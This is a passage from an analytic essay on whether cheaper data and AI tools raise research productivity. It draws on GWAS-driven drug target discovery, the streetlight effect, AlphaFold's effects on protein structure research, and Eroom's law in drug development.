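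Bloom and colleagues measure growth per researcher, while the BITNET and Landsat studies count papers, patents and collaborations. If free Landsat images bring in twice as many scientists, who together write twice as many papers, output doubles but research productivity doesn't change.

The national trend cannot show how much the internet helped, because nearly every American researcher was online by the end of the 1990s, which left no group for comparison. Meanwhile, the easier problems had been solved, and research budgets had grown, perhaps enough to fund weaker projects. The same figures could therefore mean that the internet did nothing or that it prevented a much steeper fall.

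A moderate boost to research productivity from the internet could easily be hidden in the figures of Bloom and colleagues, but a tenfold boost across the whole economy would almost certainly have shown. To offset it, other factors would have had to make research about ten times less productive over the same years, and a decline of that size takes 45 years at 5% a year.

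## Genome data and the search for drug targets

A moderate gain from cheap information is easier to find in a single field with good records, such as drug research. Databases record when scientists linked a gene to a disease, when companies started projects on it, and which drugs reached patients. Drug research also differs from the Landsat case because researchers still need years of physical testing after they get the data, whereas the Landsat pictures were the observations scientists needed.

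The Human Genome Project finished in 2003 and gave every laboratory a free reference copy of human DNA, including more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins. Researchers looking for the gene behind a disease no longer had to map that stretch of DNA themselves, and the price of reading a person's genetic variants soon fell steeply. When scientists presented a first draft of the genome in 2000, President Clinton said it would "revolutionize" the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. Hermosilla and Lemus (2019) note in *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science* that almost fifteen years after the project ended, people were still dying of largely the same causes. The data may have led companies to poor targets, or good drugs may take longer than that to arrive.

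### From a gene to a drug

Much of the new data comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). A GWAS compares the DNA of people who have a disease with the DNA of people who don't, to find variants that are more common in the patients. It scans the whole genome, so researchers don't have to guess which genes matter. If a study made a million independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about 50,000 variants would pass by chance. Researchers therefore require a result that chance would produce less than once in 20 million comparisons.

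The first genome-wide association study (GWAS) appeared in 2005. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,526 such studies in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*. They linked 8,285 genes to diseases and saw no sign that new links were running out.

A link between a variant and a disease is still a long way from a drug. Researchers have to:

1. work out which gene the variant affects, since most variants don't change a protein directly and may act on a gene some distance away
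2. find out whether patients have too much or too little of the gene's activity, and so whether a drug should block it or boost it
3. check that a drug can act on the protein at all
4. make a suitable molecule and test it in cells and animals
5. test it in patients

Even the first step, identifying the gene through which a variant affects disease, is unreliable. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compared ways of choosing the gene, using drug trials for 445 diseases. A widely used machine-learning score was no better at picking future approved targets than choosing the gene nearest to the variant. Tsepilov and colleagues report that their newer model beats the nearest-gene rule, but they tested it on gene–disease pairs that experts already accept, which is probably an easier task.

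### Simple and complex diseases

Hermosilla and Lemus asked whether GWAS results led companies to start more drug projects, and whether the answer depended on the biology of the disease. They followed 1,306 diseases from 2003 to 2012 and counted the new projects entering the earliest stage of development each year. For each disease they also added up the published GWAS links, giving older ones slightly less weight.

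They measured a disease's complexity in two ways. The first was the number of genes or variants linked to it, since a disease with many causes is less likely to have a single effective treatment. The second was the number of other diseases that shared those genes or variants, since a drug that acts on a widely shared gene is more likely to have side effects. Parkinson's disease and short-sightedness, for instance, share three genes. An algorithm then sorted the diseases into five groups.

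| Group | Share of diseases | Average number of linked genes | Rise in new projects with 1% more GWAS knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 35% | 5 | 1.12% |
| Second | 24% | 41 | 0.74% |
| Third | 21% | 115 | 0.32% |
| Fourth | 14% | 313 | 0.52% |
| Most complex | 6% | 1,144 | 0.06% (not significant) |

GWAS knowledge was associated with many more drug projects for simple diseases, but with no detectable increase for the most complex diseases, which include many cancers. A third factor, such as a burst of interest in certain diseases, could have increased both GWAS research and drug projects. To test this, Hermosilla and Lemus shuffled the publication histories among diseases with similar amounts of GWAS research. The real effects in the two simplest groups were larger than 99% of those in the shuffled data, so the timing of the findings seems to matter.

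The measure of complexity has a weakness, because scientists find more genes for diseases they study more. A disease with 1,144 known genes may be complex, but it is also well studied, and one more study may add little to what companies already know. Hermosilla and Lemus got similar results when they measured complexity using only research published by 2005, but that research was also concentrated on popular diseases. They also count projects started, which does not measure the quality of those projects.

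### False leads

*Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) examined the quality of companies' projects, using patent applications to track which genes they worked on and for which diseases. After a genome-wide association study reported a link between a gene and a disease, the average number of applications on that combination more than doubled. Applications had not risen beforehand, which suggests that the companies were responding to the study.

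The average GWAS in the data reported 14 new gene–disease links, but later, larger studies failed to confirm 12 of them. About a third of the patenting went to these false positives, and that patenting led to neither highly cited patents nor new drug molecules. Companies as a group still chose much better than chance, since a company that picked at random from an average study would have put about 86% of its effort into false leads.

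Companies with domain knowledge started fewer projects in response to GWAS results and chose better targets than companies without it, which pursued more false positives. Tranchero counted a company as having domain knowledge if its scientists had published on the gene before the GWAS came out, even in connection with another disease. BITNET and Landsat mostly helped outsiders catch up, whereas GWAS results made the ability to judge them more valuable. The results were just as open to everyone, but following up a bad one was expensive.

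### The streetlight effect

Accurate data can also waste effort if they point to a good option and draw people away from seeking the best one. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Tranchero, call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* explains it with a model in which several researchers choose among projects in two rounds.

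In one of their numerical examples, five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone sees the results of the first round before choosing again, and researchers can share a project without reducing its value. With no data, the researchers try all five projects, one each. Each researcher can expect 3.6 in the first round and about 11 in the second, when everyone moves to the best project found, for a total of 14.6.

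Now suppose that a database shows at the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who takes it twice earns 12. A researcher who tries an unknown project first can expect to earn 3.6 and then 7.8, for a total of 11.4. All five therefore take the known project, and nobody finds one worth 15. Each earns less than they would with no data, because a researcher who explores bears the whole loss if the search fails, while everyone benefits if it succeeds.

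The example depends on having only two rounds. With a third round, a lone explorer could expect at least 19.2, compared with 18 for staying put, so someone would explore. The effect should therefore be strongest when researchers need results quickly, for instance before a grant runs out.

In an online experiment with 180 participants in December 2024, people behaved much as the model predicts. Groups of five looked for gems hidden behind five mountains, and each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In some rounds the organisers revealed one gem at the start. When it was a ruby, the medium prize, the share of hidden mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points, and their chance of finding a diamond in rounds that contained one fell by 56 percentage points. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, while revealing a diamond raised earnings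 a great deal.

Total earnings fell by only about 5% when the organisers revealed a ruby, because rubies paid quite well and a diamond could pay for two rounds at most. A scientific breakthrough can stay useful for decades, so missing one would be a bigger loss. Competition weakened the effect, which disappeared when only the first player to choose a mountain was paid.

### Early leads in genetics

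Two rare diseases show how this might happen in science. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later research focused on that gene, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a bowel disease, turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

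Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 4,760 diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence for each gene–disease link, and sorted the diseases by the best gene found by 2000. According to their abstract, diseases with a promising but second-best gene were 16 percentage points less likely than diseases with only weak leads to yield a breakthrough later. The detailed results show a gap of 10.5 points across all diseases, and a delay of 1.7 years. The gap was 16.5 points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, and was not significant in the quarter with the most.

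Diseases with promising early genes may differ from the rest in other ways, so the team also looked at genes that humans share with laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to study them earlier. In some diseases, more of the shared genes happen to be of medium value, so scientists are more likely to find a medium-value gene early simply because it is convenient to study. For Tangier disease, 7 of the 27 shared genes were of medium value, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

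This method gives a much larger effect, a 60-point fall in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 16 years, but these numbers are probably far too high. The comparison group now includes diseases whose breakthrough gene was already known by 2000, which widens the gap. The method also assumes that the mix of mouse genes affects breakthroughs only through what scientists find first. But if more of a disease's genes have medium value, fewer may have high value, and there may be less to discover.

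The evidence that early finds narrow the search is stronger. After scientists found a medium-value gene for a disease, the number of new genes they explored fell by 24% of the average, and it had not been falling beforehand. Even among diseases for which scientists eventually found a high-value gene, they took longer to find it if they had found a medium-value one first.

These early finds mostly date from before genome-wide data was cheap, when scientists studied a few genes at a time. Hoelzemann and colleagues argue for "floodlights" that cover a whole field, and name the Human Genome Project and Landsat as examples. Their results are therefore a reason to be wary of patchy data, and of AI models trained on it, more than of cheap data in general.

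Even with wide coverage, though, the search for drug targets can stay narrow. In *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery*, Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) dated almost 28 million pieces of evidence linking genes to diseases. New genetic links have surged, but new target genes have not kept up, because most recent links fall in stretches of DNA that earlier studies had already implicated.

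### Genetic support and success in trials

The best evidence in favour of genetic data comes from drugs already tested in patients. Only about 10% of drug programmes that enter trials end in approval, and the most common reason for failure is that the drug doesn't work. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease against a collection of known links between genes and diseases. It counted a pair as having genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one.

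Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first trials to the market. The advantage rose to 3.7 times when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, and it was largest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works. If 10% of all programmes succeed and 7% of all programmes have genetic support, the success rate is about 23% with support and 9% without. A company would then need to take about four drugs with support into trials for each approval, compared with 11 without. Each trial would take as long as before, but more of the drugs tested would be approved.

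Newer studies also find an advantage for targets with genetic evidence. In *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas* (2026), the approval rate was 13.6% for these targets and 4.6% for others. Tsepilov and colleagues found a 4.8-fold advantage when the evidence included a variant that changes the protein and the gene was linked to diseases in two to five areas of medicine. Genetics can also help predict side effects. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, found that a side effect was twice as likely when the drug's target had a genetic link to a similar trait.

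All these studies are retrospective, and companies had often chosen the drugs for reasons other than genetics. For example, a GWAS linked the gene TSLP to adult asthma in 2011, but a trial of tezepelumab, a drug that blocks the TSLP protein, began in asthma patients the same year, so its developers had almost certainly picked the target already. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore warns that the benefit of choosing targets by genetics in advance is still unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019) provide some forward-looking evidence in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, where they found that genetic evidence predicted later successes for single-gene diseases.

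Circularity is also a risk, because Tsepilov and colleagues trained their gene-picking model partly on targets from advanced trials, which could make genetic evidence look better at predicting success in those trials. *ct-validation* points out that the 2.6 figure is hard for outsiders to check because it relies on a commercial database, and describes an open alternative. Still, several teams have found a two- to threefold advantage with different data, and bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

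Drugs with genetic support can do better in trials even if most genetic links never lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that four of 19 genes that cause rare single-gene forms of diabetes or related syndromes were targets of drugs on the market. Among 862 genes from GWAS, they found only three more. Genetic support is a good reason to prefer one plausible drug to another, but researchers with a list of 862 genes still have a lot of testing to do.

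### Misdirection or delay

Misdirection and delay are hard to tell apart in the first decade after a data release, since both produce many findings and few drugs. Trial results should distinguish them. Drugs with genetic support do much better in trials than other drugs, which would not happen if the data mainly misled companies. The misdirection that Tranchero found also happens mostly at an early stage, when mistakes cost less. If patenting doubles and a third of the increase is wasted, the rest still goes to links that later studies confirm.

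Delay probably explains more of the disappointment. Minikel and colleagues cite estimates that drug programmes based on genetic findings reached their first trial an average of 13 years after the finding, and approval after 21 years. At that pace, a drug based on one of the first GWAS in 2005 would reach patients in 2026. Most of the genetic links that could support a drug are much newer. Companies had taken only 1.1% of the genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials.

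Falaguera and colleagues studied 433 new targets of drugs approved since 2000 and found that, from about 2015, the supporting evidence tended to come before approval instead of after it. Part of this shift was inevitable, because a drug approved in 2003 could not have been supported by a GWAS. The number of new targets entering trials each year has meanwhile fallen, so there is little sign so far that the data have led companies to try a wider range of targets.

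Some of the delay also seems to come from companies' choices. Minikel and colleagues found 1,147 targets that genetic evidence linked to at least one disease and for which a drug had already reached trials. Companies had tested drugs for only a third of these targets against any disease that the genetic evidence supported. For the rest, they had a drug that people could take and a genetic reason to test it, but had not run the trial.

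If the first trial comes after an average of 13 years and approval after 21, trials and approval take about eight years. This is a rough estimate because the two averages come from different sets of drugs, but it suggests that more than half of the delay occurs before any patient receives the drug. Researchers spend that time finding the right gene, working out what it does and making a molecule, and better predictions could shorten at least some of that work.

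## AlphaFold as a natural experiment

Much of the time between a genetic finding and a drug goes to working out what a protein does and making a molecule that acts on it. Both jobs are easier when scientists know the protein's shape. Scientists used to need a laboratory experiment to reliably find the shape of a protein unlike any whose shape was already known. In 2021 Google DeepMind released the shapes that its AI system AlphaFold2 (AlphaFold from here on) had predicted for hundreds of thousands of proteins, free for anyone to use. Economists have since studied the release closely because it suddenly made one well-defined step of research almost free.

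### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional structure. The structure determines what the protein can bind to, and most drugs work by binding to a protein. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called a protease to copy itself. Biologists published the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit its binding site, and US regulators approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995.

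The order of a protein's amino acids is cheap to find because DNA encodes it, but the protein's structure is expensive to determine. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers purify the protein, grow crystals, fire X-rays at them and infer the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Many attempts fail, and one large programme finished fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Since the 1970s scientists have solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those whose sequence they know.

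AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It compares related proteins across many species, because amino acids that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Since 1994, a contest held every two years has tested such methods on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The organisers consider a prediction that scores 90 out of 100 to be as accurate as an experiment. Winners rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold scored nearly 60. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million structures.

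Changes in scientists' work are a better measure of AlphaFold's benefit than the cost of determining the same structures by experiment. At $100,000 each, 200 million experiments would have cost $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid. AlphaFold's release makes a good natural experiment because its accuracy surprised the field and it is clear which task it affected.

### Experiments continued

Hill and Stein first asked whether AlphaFold's predictions had replaced experiments. They counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. Deposits stayed level or rose slightly after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. The leading journals *Cell*, *Nature* and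 *Science* kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

AlphaFold also gives each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. If experimenters had left the easy proteins to AlphaFold, they would have moved towards proteins with low scores, but the average score of the proteins they solved fell by only one point.

These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Some laboratories may have dropped experiments they no longer needed while others started new ones. But if predictions had replaced experiments on a large scale in the first three years, deposits would almost certainly have fallen.

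Experiments still had several uses, including catching AlphaFold's errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. Such errors matter to a chemist trying to fit a molecule into a small pocket in a protein.

Another was to study proteins that change shape. AlphaFold usually predicts one default shape, and its predictions of alternative shapes are often wrong or missing, according to a review by Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024). In an experiment, researchers can choose the conditions and see the protein bound to a drug or another protein. Some groups now combine the two approaches. AIhub's *Towards experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a project that uses experimental data to help AlphaFold model how proteins move.

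Structural biologists may also prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, whether or not anyone needs it. Hill and Stein take this possibility seriously but point out that good journals still publish the results. Publication is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the reviewers are often structural biologists too.

The same problem affects a survey in a later version of their paper, quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a professors' group that is very critical of the AI industry. Only 6% of the structural biologists surveyed said they always or mostly trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, while 71% said they never or rarely did. Structural biologists know the technique's faults best, but they also have the most to lose if experiments become unnecessary.

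### Predictions as starting models

AlphaFold did change how laboratories carry out these experiments. The X-ray pattern records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both to locate the atoms. They usually fill the gap with molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess. The two proteins generally need to share at least 30% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold, a laboratory working on a protein without such a relative often had to use a slower method.

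A predicted structure can also serve as the first guess. Among proteins with no detectable similarity to any solved one, the share of X-ray structures solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, among X-ray structures solved this way with a reported starting model, more than 50% of those without a solved relative had used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of the rest. The change began soon after the release and was largest where laboratories had lacked a starting model, so AlphaFold was almost certainly the cause.

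The predictions made experiments easier rather than unnecessary, so in economists' terms they were more a complement to experiments than a substitute. The total number of structures hardly changed, probably because the predictions helped late in the process and mattered most for a minority of proteins. Only 13% of the structures in the sample had no known relative, and a laboratory still had to purify each protein and grow its crystals before it could use a prediction as a starting model.

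### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists use protein structures without solving any themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for instance, had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that it joined two other proteins to form the complex that the egg protein binds. They tested this with further experiments and published the result in 2024.

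To see whether such cases were common, Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins in a database whose staff link each protein to the important papers about it. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold arrived, so its predictions added little about them. These "solved" proteins are the comparison group. For the other 92%, the prediction was often the first detailed structure anyone had seen.

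The two groups were very different to begin with. From 2017 to 2020 the average solved protein had 4.83 papers and the average unsolved one 0.55. Suppose that research on both would have grown by 10% without AlphaFold. Solved proteins would have gained 0.48 papers each and unsolved proteins only 0.06, so a comparison of the numbers added would show unsolved proteins falling behind even though nothing had changed. Hill and Stein therefore compare proportional growth:

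relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

By this measure, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones from 2022 to 2024, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted. By 2024 the gain had reached 35 to 40%. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before the release.

The gain for unsolved proteins is relative to solved ones. In the simplest count, Hill and Stein's estimates imply that papers per year fell to 61% of their earlier level for solved proteins and to 71% for unsolved ones. The 16% rise is the ratio of the two (0.71 ÷ 0.61). Papers per year probably fell mostly because curators take time to add recent papers to the database. The figures still cannot show how much protein research grew overall. Unsolved proteins accounted for a little under half of the papers, so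 a 22% gain would have raised the total by about 10% if none of the extra papers replaced work on other proteins, and not at all if biologists just switched from one protein to another.

There is good reason to think AlphaFold caused at least part of the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely than papers about solved ones to cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein also compared very short proteins, which DeepMind left out of the database, with slightly longer ones it included. Research on the longer ones grew much faster, although the estimate for 2024 ranges from a twofold to a 200-fold increase, so only its direction is informative.

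Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a similar conclusion with different data. Among papers that use structural information, the share about genes without an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher by 2025 than expected from a comparison with papers that don't rely on structures.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 35% gain would mean that about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins in 2024 existed because of AlphaFold, but only about 2% of all protein papers cited it. Many scientists probably used a prediction without citing it, or built on work that had used one. If not, something else must have contributed to the rise.

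### Whether experimenters moved to new ground

Experimental structures are also the data that later AI systems learn from, so it matters which proteins laboratories choose. Here the studies disagree.

Sun and colleagues call a structure novel if no earlier one in the archive had a very similar sequence. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold's release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. Papers that cited AlphaFold covered 38.3% more novel sequences than papers from the same period that didn't.

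Mohnen and Gans find almost the reverse. They followed 530,495 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts confidently along their whole length with those it predicts poorly. Confident predictions raised the number of deposited structures by 41%, but the increase came from follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure, which rose by 64%. This work often showed a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, which AlphaFold cannot reliably predict. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The proteins that laboratories did solve for the first time tended to be close relatives of proteins with known structures, and structures from new protein families became rarer.

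Hill and Stein describe a third study, in which Qian (2026) reports a shift away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially those with little demand from other scientists.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study by the research group Innovation Growth Lab, compared scientists instead of proteins. It found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures, and their structures tended to be more novel. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

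| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All structures, before and after the release | Little change in number or in prediction confidence |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of novel structures, against its earlier trend | Decline in novelty stopped |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with confident and poor predictions | More follow-up work, no more first structures |
| Qian | Proteins within the same narrow class | Shift away from the best-predicted |
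| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Scientists who did and didn't build on AlphaFold | Users submitted more structures, and more novel ones |

Some of these results are compatible. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole 45% gain among its users, the total would have risen only slightly. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. If those scientists would otherwise have produced a third fewer, AlphaFold would have raised the field's total by about 7%. An increase of that size is easy to miss because the archive's numbers vary from quarter to quarter.

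But AlphaFold probably did not cause the whole gain. Scientists choose whether to use it, and Hill and Stein cite Yu (2026), who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with similar non-users, but acknowledge they cannot rule out differences in resources or plans. The 38.3% figure from Sun and colleagues has a similar weakness, since a scientist working on an unfamiliar protein has more reason to look up a prediction and cite it.

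Qian's result can also fit with the others. Hill and Stein average over all proteins, while Qian looks within narrow classes. If biologists moved to less well-predicted members of each class but did more work in the well-predicted classes, the overall average would stay the same. The studies also use different confidence thresholds. Mohnen and Gans count a part of a protein as usefully predicted if its confidence score is at least 70, whereas Qian finds a shift away from proteins with an average score above 90. A prediction that scores 75 can be a good starting model and still leave plenty to measure, while one that scores 95 may leave little.

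The conflict over first structures is harder to resolve. Mohnen and Gans study only proteins that were in the curated database before 2017, while Sun and colleagues include every protein in the archive, so only Sun and colleagues count work on recently discovered proteins. They assume that the decline in novelty would have continued in a straight line, but it might have levelled off anyway. Mohnen and Gans have a better comparison group and allow for differences such as how well known a protein already was, which makes their result somewhat more convincing for the proteins they cover.

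The 41% increase that Mohnen and Gans found is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's flat total, because AlphaFold predicts most proteins well. A rise of that size should have shown up in the archive unless laboratories did much less work on poorly predicted proteins, and there is no sign of that in the average confidence score. Mohnen and Gans's data run to 2025, so part of the increase may have come after the period Hill and Stein studied.

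If the direction of these findings is right, AlphaFold mildly encourages experimenters to work where looking is easiest (the streetlight effect), even as it broadens other biologists' interests. Laboratories are paid to answer current questions, and no one rewards them for supplying data on remote protein families that would help train the next model.

The predictions may also have spread opportunities among more universities. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, report that AlphaFold helped lower-ranked universities publish protein research in top journals, much as BITNET had benefited middle-ranked universities.

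### Drug research and the next bottleneck

Hill and Stein looked for early signs that AlphaFold was speeding up the search for drugs, as many people expected it to. They used ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Comparing solved and unsolved proteins as before, they found no significant rise in tests on unsolved proteins in the three years after the release.

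The estimate for drug tests is a relative rise of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so drug tests could have grown as much as basic research did. Only about 1% of the proteins had any tests. ChEMBL would also miss much of the work that matters most, because companies often keep their results private.

Other measures of applied research are mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who used AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations to their own work. Patents were more likely to cite these researchers, but other recent advances in structural biology brought similar gains.

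If drug research has not responded to AlphaFold, one explanation is that scientists had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this, citing a US government programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

They think it more likely that companies don't yet know what the unsolved proteins do. Before anyone spends money testing molecules against a protein, biologists have to show that it plays a part in a disease, usually by disabling it in cells or animals. Biologists already knew that HIV could not spread without its protease when they solved the protease's structure. AlphaFold supplied structures for thousands of human proteins but did not show which ones play a part in disease. If they are right, the bottleneck has moved from finding a protein's shape to finding its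 role, which still takes physical tests.

The response to genetic data supports this explanation. Tranchero found that patent applications on a gene and a disease more than doubled after a study linked the two. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, the later version of Hill and Stein's paper finds a much smaller response to AlphaFold in medical patents. A protein's structure mainly helps a company that already has a reason to work on the protein, and a genetic link provides that reason.

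Basic research may be starting to supply the missing reasons. By 2024, the number of papers on how unsolved proteins relate to disease had risen by more than half relative to the number for solved proteins. If drug tests follow, they should appear in the data over the next few years. Their continued absence would be much stronger evidence of a bottleneck than the present noisy result.

Approved drugs will take longer. Hill and Stein put the usual path to approval at 10 to 15 years, so a drug project begun on a newly predicted protein in July 2021 would normally reach approval between 2031 and 2036. Saquinavir was approved only six years after the protease structure was published, but regulators had created faster procedures for the AIDS emergency. Even on that timetable, the first such drug would not reach patients until 2027.

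## High-throughput screening and the rising cost of new drugs

It is too soon to count the drugs that began with an AlphaFold prediction. But drug companies have made other steps of their research far cheaper since the 1980s, and enough time has passed to see the results. One of the best-documented of these steps is high-throughput screening, in which robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds against a target.

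### Screening by robot

A typical campaign starts with a protein that a company wants to block. Robots put a little of the protein into each of the hundreds of small wells on a plastic plate, add a different compound to each well, and measure whether the protein still works. They repeat this until they have tested the company's whole collection of compounds. A compound that blocks the protein in this test is called a hit. Chemists retest the hits and alter their structures to try to get a lead, a compound worth developing into a drug. One screening specialist told the trade journalist Patrick McGee that screening finds "weak starting points" for chemists to improve, and could never have delivered more drugs by itself.

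Other steps became cheaper too. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list these gains:

| Step | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Compounds one chemist can make in a year | Perhaps 800 times as many, through the 1980s and 1990s |
| Cost of testing a collection against a protein | One-tenth of the mid-1990s cost |
| Working hours to solve a protein structure with X-rays | At least 1,000 times fewer than 50 years earlier |
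| Speed of DNA sequencing | More than a billion times faster than in the 1970s |

### Eroom's law

New drugs nevertheless became far more expensive. In 2012 the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after the law that describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Over 60 years, that adds up to a roughly hundredfold fall:

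2^(60/9) ≈ 100

As Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept growing. Most of the money went to candidates that failed.

This trend, like the national figures on research productivity, cannot show what would have happened without the cheaper tools. But the tools improved by factors of ten to a billion, so either something very large offset these gains or the tools sped up steps that weren't holding drug research back. In *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, Silver (2023) argues that antibiotic researchers adopted new technologies without working out which step limited the rest.

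### Why costs rose

Part of the cause is the success of earlier drugs. When a patent expires, the price often falls to about a tenth, and the drug works as well as before. These generics now fill more than 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new antidepressant has to beat the cheap ones already available, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, which nobody has had much success treating. Standards have also risen. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried many drugs on patients in ways that may have been very productive but that, in Scannell's words, "would cause horror today".

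Another common explanation is that companies found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this is circular if the only evidence for it is that research has become less efficient. Chemists also haven't run out of molecules to make or proteins to target.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry has used up its good tests. Laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, identified drugs so effective that companies have little reason to use the models again. Poor tests, such as fast-growing cancer cells in a dish, find few cures and so stay in use for decades. The average predictive validity of the remaining tests therefore falls, even as each test gets cheaper.

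Stroke research shows how misleading a poor test can be. A 2007 review, which Scannell, Bosley and colleagues cite in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, counted at least 883 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and only two clearly worked. Timing was part of the problem. Researchers typically gave one failed drug, tirilazad, to animals 10 minutes after the stroke, but patients in the trials typically got it after five hours.

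This account fits the history of stroke and cancer drugs, but it remains a hypothesis because hardly anyone measured the predictive validity of the older tests. Scannell also has a commercial interest in it, since his consultancy advises firms that sell disease models.

### Whether the trend has turned

The decline stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have roughly doubled since. Even if research spending had stayed flat, a doubling would have reversed only one of the nearly seven halvings. Each new drug also suits fewer patients on average, partly because companies have moved towards rare diseases. In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) still put the cost of an approved drug at 100 times the 1950 level. The trend has turned when measured by the number of drugs, but the improvement for patients is probably smaller.

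Better tests may explain much of the upturn. Many rare diseases have a single genetic cause, which laboratories can reproduce fairly faithfully, and genetic testing identifies the patients who share it. Drug Target Review describes how the companies Vertex and Regeneron choose diseases with unusually strong genetic evidence. This fits the earlier finding that drugs with genetic support succeed more often in trials. Cheap DNA sequencing helped companies choose better targets and patients here, but decades after it arrived.

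### Seventy searches for an antibiotic

Antibiotics are the clearest example of how a much larger search can fail. The first complete genome of a bacterium, published in 1995, let companies search all of its genes for new drug targets, which led the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) to return to antibiotics. In *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), Payne and colleagues report that GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns in seven years. Three campaigns tested compounds against living bacteria, and the other 67 tested up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated targets.

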